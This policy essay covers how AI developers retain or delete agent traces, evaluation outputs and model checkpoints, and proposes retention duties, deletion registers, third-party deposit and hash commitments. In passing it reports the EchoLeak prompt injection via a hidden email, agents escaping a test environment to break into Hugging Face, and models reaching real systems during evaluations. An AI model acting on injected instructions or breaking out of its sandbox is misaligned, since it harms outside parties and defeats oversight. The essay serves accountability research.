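Developers have good reasons to keep logs for at least a few weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic changed its policy to retain usage logs for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span several sessions, according to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*. Logs can also help developers improve their products. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project for which OpenAI reportedly hired hundreds of contractors to review conversations.

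Agent traces help engineers find out why an agent went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack but not why the agent acted on those instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email, the prompts that followed, the model's reasoning and its outputs.

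The same details could hurt the developer in court. A trace might show that an agent recognised a danger and carried on, or that a safety filter had failed in the same way a month earlier.

Users often have copies of their conversations. Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε* reports that a newspaper found about a dozen court cases in two years in which chatbot transcripts came up as evidence, many of them recovered from users' devices. But users rarely have the model's full reasoning or the records of the software around it, so a developer that deletes those may destroy the only copy.

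Retention periods are already short. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Slack's *ChatGPT Agents* page states that customers using OpenAI's workplace agents choose a retention period of at least 90 days, and that OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

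Suppose a developer keeps agent traces for 90 days and expects a law to require it to report serious incidents from January. In October it cuts the period to seven days. An agent corrupts a customer's accounts in mid-January, and the customer notices in February, after the developer has deleted the trace. The developer could present the October change as a privacy improvement, and many customers would welcome it.

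Some customers want a zero-retention contract, under which the developer doesn't normally store what they send or what the model returns. Palantir has pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of this kind, and Global Security Mag also reports that Nvidia limits Anthropic's models to less sensitive work. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to offer such contracts. That reason doesn't apply to traces from the agents a developer uses on its own code or in its own tests. If the developer stopped keeping those traces shortly before a reporting duty began, it would need a different explanation.

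With its June change, Anthropic instead kept more logs, even though important customers objected. This is a single company's decision, but it shows that the security value of logs can outweigh both customer pressure and any legal risk from the logs.

A developer could also log an agent's actions but not its reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before the agent does anything visible. A log without the reasoning would look complete to anyone who didn't know what the system had produced. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, but that is a better reason to read the reasoning cautiously than to discard it.

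Developers currently have to report few incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the state defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A narrow duty gives developers little reason to delete traces of near misses. If legislators proposed a wider duty, developers would have more reason to delete those traces before it took effect.

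### Evaluation data

While engineers are fixing a model, they need its evaluation outputs to see exactly how it failed. After release they mostly need the score, so the outputs become much less useful to them just as regulators and journalists become interested.

An overall success rate doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a developer gives a model ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks and reports a success rate of 20%. The model might solve the same 20 tasks every time and never solve the other 80. Or it might have a 20% chance on each attempt at every task, in which case it would solve about 89 of the 100 at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The difference matters because a hacker can usually try more than once.

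Outputs can also reveal a fault in the test itself. TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic could find these incidents only because it had kept the runs. It then published the incidents, which suggests that a developer that controls embarrassing logs won't necessarily hide them.

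Others can check a score only if the developer keeps the grading records as well as the model's answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends recording what the grader was given, the marking scheme it used and its decision. Without these, nobody can tell whether the model failed a task or the grader marked it wrongly.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders have highly limited access to developers' internal evaluation results. A developer could therefore delete its failed runs and publish a report that looked normal.

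Engineers discard evaluation runs for good reasons, such as a crashed server or a mistake in the test questions. Error messages would support that explanation, as would evidence that staff discarded the runs before anyone saw the scores. If staff looked at the scores first and discarded mainly the runs with alarming results, technical faults would be a poor explanation.

A developer that expects to have to publish a result may also decide not to run the test, as in the economic models where mandatory disclosure discourages testing. Skipping the test leaves even less evidence than deleting the result. The developer may have an innocent reason, such as the cost of the test or nearly full marks for every recent model. An investigator could compare the abandoned test with those the developer continued. If the developer dropped a cheap test of biological knowledge and kept running expensive coding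 tests, cost would probably not explain the choice. Written staff proposals for the abandoned test would be better evidence, if any exist.

### Checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints mainly to resume training after a failure. MLCommons, an industry group that publishes computing benchmarks, cites Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, which used 16,000 chips and was interrupted by 419 failures in 54 days. Once training ends, most checkpoints have little practical use, though researchers may want some to study when an ability first appeared.

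An outsider might want old checkpoints to test what a model could do at an earlier date. Suppose a developer tells a regulator in June that it has just discovered that its new model can find serious software flaws. A checkpoint from February would let the regulator test whether the model could already do this when staff began using it internally. If the developer has deleted that checkpoint, the regulator has to rely on emails and on what staff remember. Deleting an unreleased model would also prevent outsiders from repeating a worrying test.

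Some audits also require access to the model's internal workings. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model it had access to. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access. But internal access was decisive for detecting a developer that had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The audited models were small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to the largest language models. It does suggest that saved answers are a poor substitute for a checkpoint when the auditor doesn't trust whoever saved them.

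A developer can keep a checkpoint and still deny outsiders the use of it. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where their inquiry was limited to seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI had deleted the model. A developer that can refuse access has less need to delete, so stronger access rights could increase early deletion, much as better detection of woodpeckers can increase early felling of trees.

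### What storage costs

Cost is the most common innocent explanation for deletion, and for checkpoints it can be checked. A trillion-parameter model has about 2 terabytes of weights, but a full training state also includes the optimizer state, the running values that the training software needs to resume where it stopped. The full state takes 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 12 to 16 terabytes for a model of this size. MLCommons uses a figure of 15 terabytes, of which 13.2 are optimizer state.

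The table prices several kinds of record at $0.020 per gigabyte per month, the rate for standard storage in a billing example in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*. Its figures for evaluation transcripts are based on *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. Many of those transcripts had more than 10,000 words, and the table allows a generous 100,000 words for each. The size of a chat is an assumption.

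| Record | Size | Cost per month | Is cost a believable reason to delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,390 evaluation transcripts | 4 gigabytes | 8 cents | No |
| 10 billion text chats of 10 kilobytes each | 100 terabytes | $2,000 | No, though keeping them searchable costs more |
| Weights of one released model | 2 terabytes | $40 | No |
| Weights from 100 checkpoints | 200 terabytes | $4,000 | Hardly |
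| Full training state from 100 checkpoints | 1,200 to 1,600 terabytes | $24,000 to $32,000 | Only if nobody expects to need them |
| Every full training state from a 54-day run | 126,000 terabytes | $2.5 million | Yes |

The last row uses MLCommons's estimate that a cluster of 16,000 chips should save 155 checkpoints a day, or 8,370 over 54 days. A hundred checkpoints is therefore only a selection of those a developer saves. Lockwood, who works for the storage company VAST Data, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 real training jobs, an average of over 2,100 per job.

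The cheapest archive services charge about $0.001 per gigabyte per month, which would reduce the cost of storing 100 full training states to between $1,200 and $1,600 a month. AWS's *Amazon S3* page lists a minimum charge of 180 days for its deep archive and further fees for retrieving files, but an archive suits records that a developer may never need again.

Most of the storage cost also comes from the optimizer state, which is the part outsiders need least. An evaluator can test a model using only its weights, so a developer that wanted to save money could delete the optimizer state and keep the rest, cutting the bill by almost 90%. Cost would therefore explain little of a decision to delete the weights as well.

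Agent traces can be much larger than chats when they include screenshots. If the average trace is 100 megabytes and customers' agents run a million tasks a day, a year of traces would cost about $730,000 a month to store. That cost would be a fair reason to delete the images after a few weeks, but not to delete the text.

### Privacy and theft

Privacy is a stronger reason than cost for deleting chats, but how convincing it is depends on what else the developer does with its logs. If contractors read users' conversations to improve the product, as Ferreira reports, the developer can't easily argue that privacy prevents it from keeping a small, protected sample for investigating incidents. It could still argue that it should keep fewer conversations for both purposes.

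Theft is the more serious concern for checkpoints. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a thief needs only one copy. An old checkpoint is usually less capable than the latest model, but one saved before safety training may be more dangerous because it might answer requests that the released model refuses.

Security is a good reason to remove old checkpoints from servers that many employees can reach, but a weaker reason to destroy the last copy, because the developer could encrypt that copy and store it offline. A developer that trusts its security to protect its newest and most valuable model should be able to protect an old one. The argument would be more convincing if the developer had recently had a break-in.

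Deleting evaluation outputs would be harder to explain than deleting logs or checkpoints, because they cost almost nothing to store, rarely identify anyone and would be far less useful to a thief than the model itself. Some contain dangerous material, such as working instructions for an attack, but a developer can restrict access to those files without deleting them.

### How far the comparison holds

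The organisation with something to hide usually controls the original AI records, the catalogue and the backups, as with police files. Like old notes on a building dispute, AI records become less useful day to day but are still risky to keep. Declining to run a test is similar to a landowner refusing to let biologists survey the land.

However, engineers use logs and old test results constantly, whereas nobody at Inglewood's police department needed a shooting file from 1991 for the next day's work. A blanket purge would slow the engineers down, and some would probably object. In the record-deletion inequality, the value of keeping the record is therefore high at first and then declines, so early deletion is more likely to affect records from finished projects.

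Digital records are also easy to copy. An engineer may have saved test outputs to a personal folder, or an automatic backup may still contain them, so a manager who orders their deletion can't be sure that every copy is gone. Large checkpoints are an exception because few employees have anywhere to store a 15-terabyte file.

A developer can sometimes recreate a deleted checkpoint, but needs an earlier checkpoint, the same training data in the same order, and the original code and settings. *Verde* (2025), which proposes a way to settle disputes about training, has the parties re-run a stretch of training and save checkpoints more often. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) similarly stores only the states at the edges of each block of training and recomputes those in between. Deleting intermediate checkpoints is therefore less final than shredding a notebook, provided the developer keeps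 some full training states and has the resources to repeat the computation.

Agent traces are much harder to recreate. Ezell and colleagues explain that investigators may need the same model version, settings and software environment, and details such as what was in an online shopping basket at the time. Websites change, and the same agent may act differently on a second attempt. Investigators can therefore use a new run to learn what the agent can do, but not to establish what it did in the original run.

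The most awkward difference is how much developers delete routinely. Clearing a forest is unusual for a landowner, and a police department that shreds 23 years of files at once is at least departing from its habits. But a developer may delete more than 99% of its checkpoints in an ordinary week. Three deletions with a bad motive would be nearly impossible to pick out among these, so an investigator would need to know what the developer normally keeps.

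### Duties, schedules and registers

Legislators could require developers to keep records before requiring them to disclose any, but banning all deletion would be impractical. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips training a trillion-parameter model would write more than 14 petabytes of checkpoints a day.

A workable duty would have to be selective. It might cover all evaluation outputs, the weights of every version that staff tested for dangerous abilities or used in their work, and one set of weights from each week of training. For a 54-day run, storing the weekly weights would cost about $320 a month. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete agent logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigating. They would allow longer periods where mistakes could do more damage, such as when an agent handles money. They also want developers to record what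 changed in each new version of a model.

A developer could get around a selective duty by testing informally and not calling the result an evaluation.

Published retention schedules would give investigators the baseline they need. If a developer had to publish its schedule and every change to it, investigators could see, for example, that it cut retention from 90 days to seven in October. Existing statements provide only part of this information. OpenAI's terms for its workplace agents, for instance, cover the retention of customers' own conversations but not of traces from OpenAI's internal tests. A publication requirement wouldn't stop a developer from setting a very short period, or from shortening its period before the requirement began.

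A deletion register would record what the developer deleted, when, under which rule and on whose authority. KQED could reconstruct what Fremont's police had shredded because the city kept similar certificates. A register of checkpoints wouldn't need thousands of entries, because one line could state that the developer saved 8,370 during a run, kept eight under its weekly rule and deleted the rest. But since the developer writes the register, a manager who wants to hide a test can leave it out. Outsiders could detect the omission only if they had a separate list of what had existed.

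### Deposit with a third party

A developer could give copies of important records to an outside organisation that it can't order to delete them. Evaluation outputs are small enough to send every day. Weights are larger, but sending one set for each major version would be manageable.

The difficulty is security. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it protects the sensitive evaluation results and access credentials that companies entrust to it by isolating its networks, giving staff as few permissions as possible and watching for signs of attack. An organisation that held several developers' weights would need much stronger protection, because one break-in could expose all of them.

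Encryption would help, but it introduces another way to delete the records. If only the developer has the key, it can make the deposited copy useless by destroying the key. The two organisations could split the key with a third, such as a court or regulator, so that any two could decrypt the copy. No single organisation could then read the records or make them unreadable.

The depositary would also need clear rules on who may open the records. A depositary that depends on the developer for income or future access to models may be reluctant to hand over the records in a dispute.

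### Hash commitments

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and for a well-designed hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a checkpoint or a set of test outputs without revealing the contents. If the developer later hands over the file, anyone who has it can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is unchanged.

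A common type of hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file, and *Verde* describes the time to hash checkpoints as negligible compared with training. A developer can also use a structure called a Merkle tree to combine thousands of hashes into a single value, and later prove that a particular file's hash was among them.

But a deleted file can't be recovered from its hash. In *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training that one party carries out for another, the provider publishes the combined hash but keeps the full checkpoints itself, and must produce some of them in an audit. If it has deleted them, any penalty has to come from a contract or a law.

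Some schemes require deletion by design. In *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher hashes the checkpoints from one pass through the training data and publishes the combined value. A random draw then selects a few short segments for someone else to re-run. The researcher keeps those segments and deletes the rest. This can show that the training probably happened as claimed, without the researcher having to keep every checkpoint. However, an investigator can't test the deleted checkpoints a year later.

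Publishing hashes of files can make later deletions visible. If a developer has published hashes of 10,000 test outputs but can produce only 9,500, it has to explain the gap. An auditor who requested a random sample of 50 would find at least one missing about 92% of the time. If the developer had deleted only the three most damaging outputs, a sample of the same size would include one of them less than 2% of the time. Random checks are therefore likely to miss a small, targeted deletion, so an auditor should also request files from particular dates or on particular subjects.

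A hash can reveal only changes made to a file after the developer calculates the hash, so a manager could read the results, discard or edit the bad ones and then hash what remained. To prevent this, the testing software would have to hash each output as it appeared, and the developer would have to register the test before starting it.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a fingerprint of the model's parameters that should let a later verifier link a checkpoint to a recorded point in training. An ordinary hash can do this only if the checkpoint is identical to the file that was originally hashed. If the fingerprint works at full scale, an investigator might be able to date a leaked or surviving checkpoint even if the developer had deleted the originals.

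*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers having the chips themselves save occasional snapshots of their part of the model, or hashes of those snapshots, preferably with a digital signature. This would make it harder for a developer to leave a training run out of its records. The proposal is for agreements between countries, and the paper estimates it is one to five years away.

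None of these methods would help if a developer decided not to run a dangerous-capability test, because there would be no file to fingerprint, store or list.
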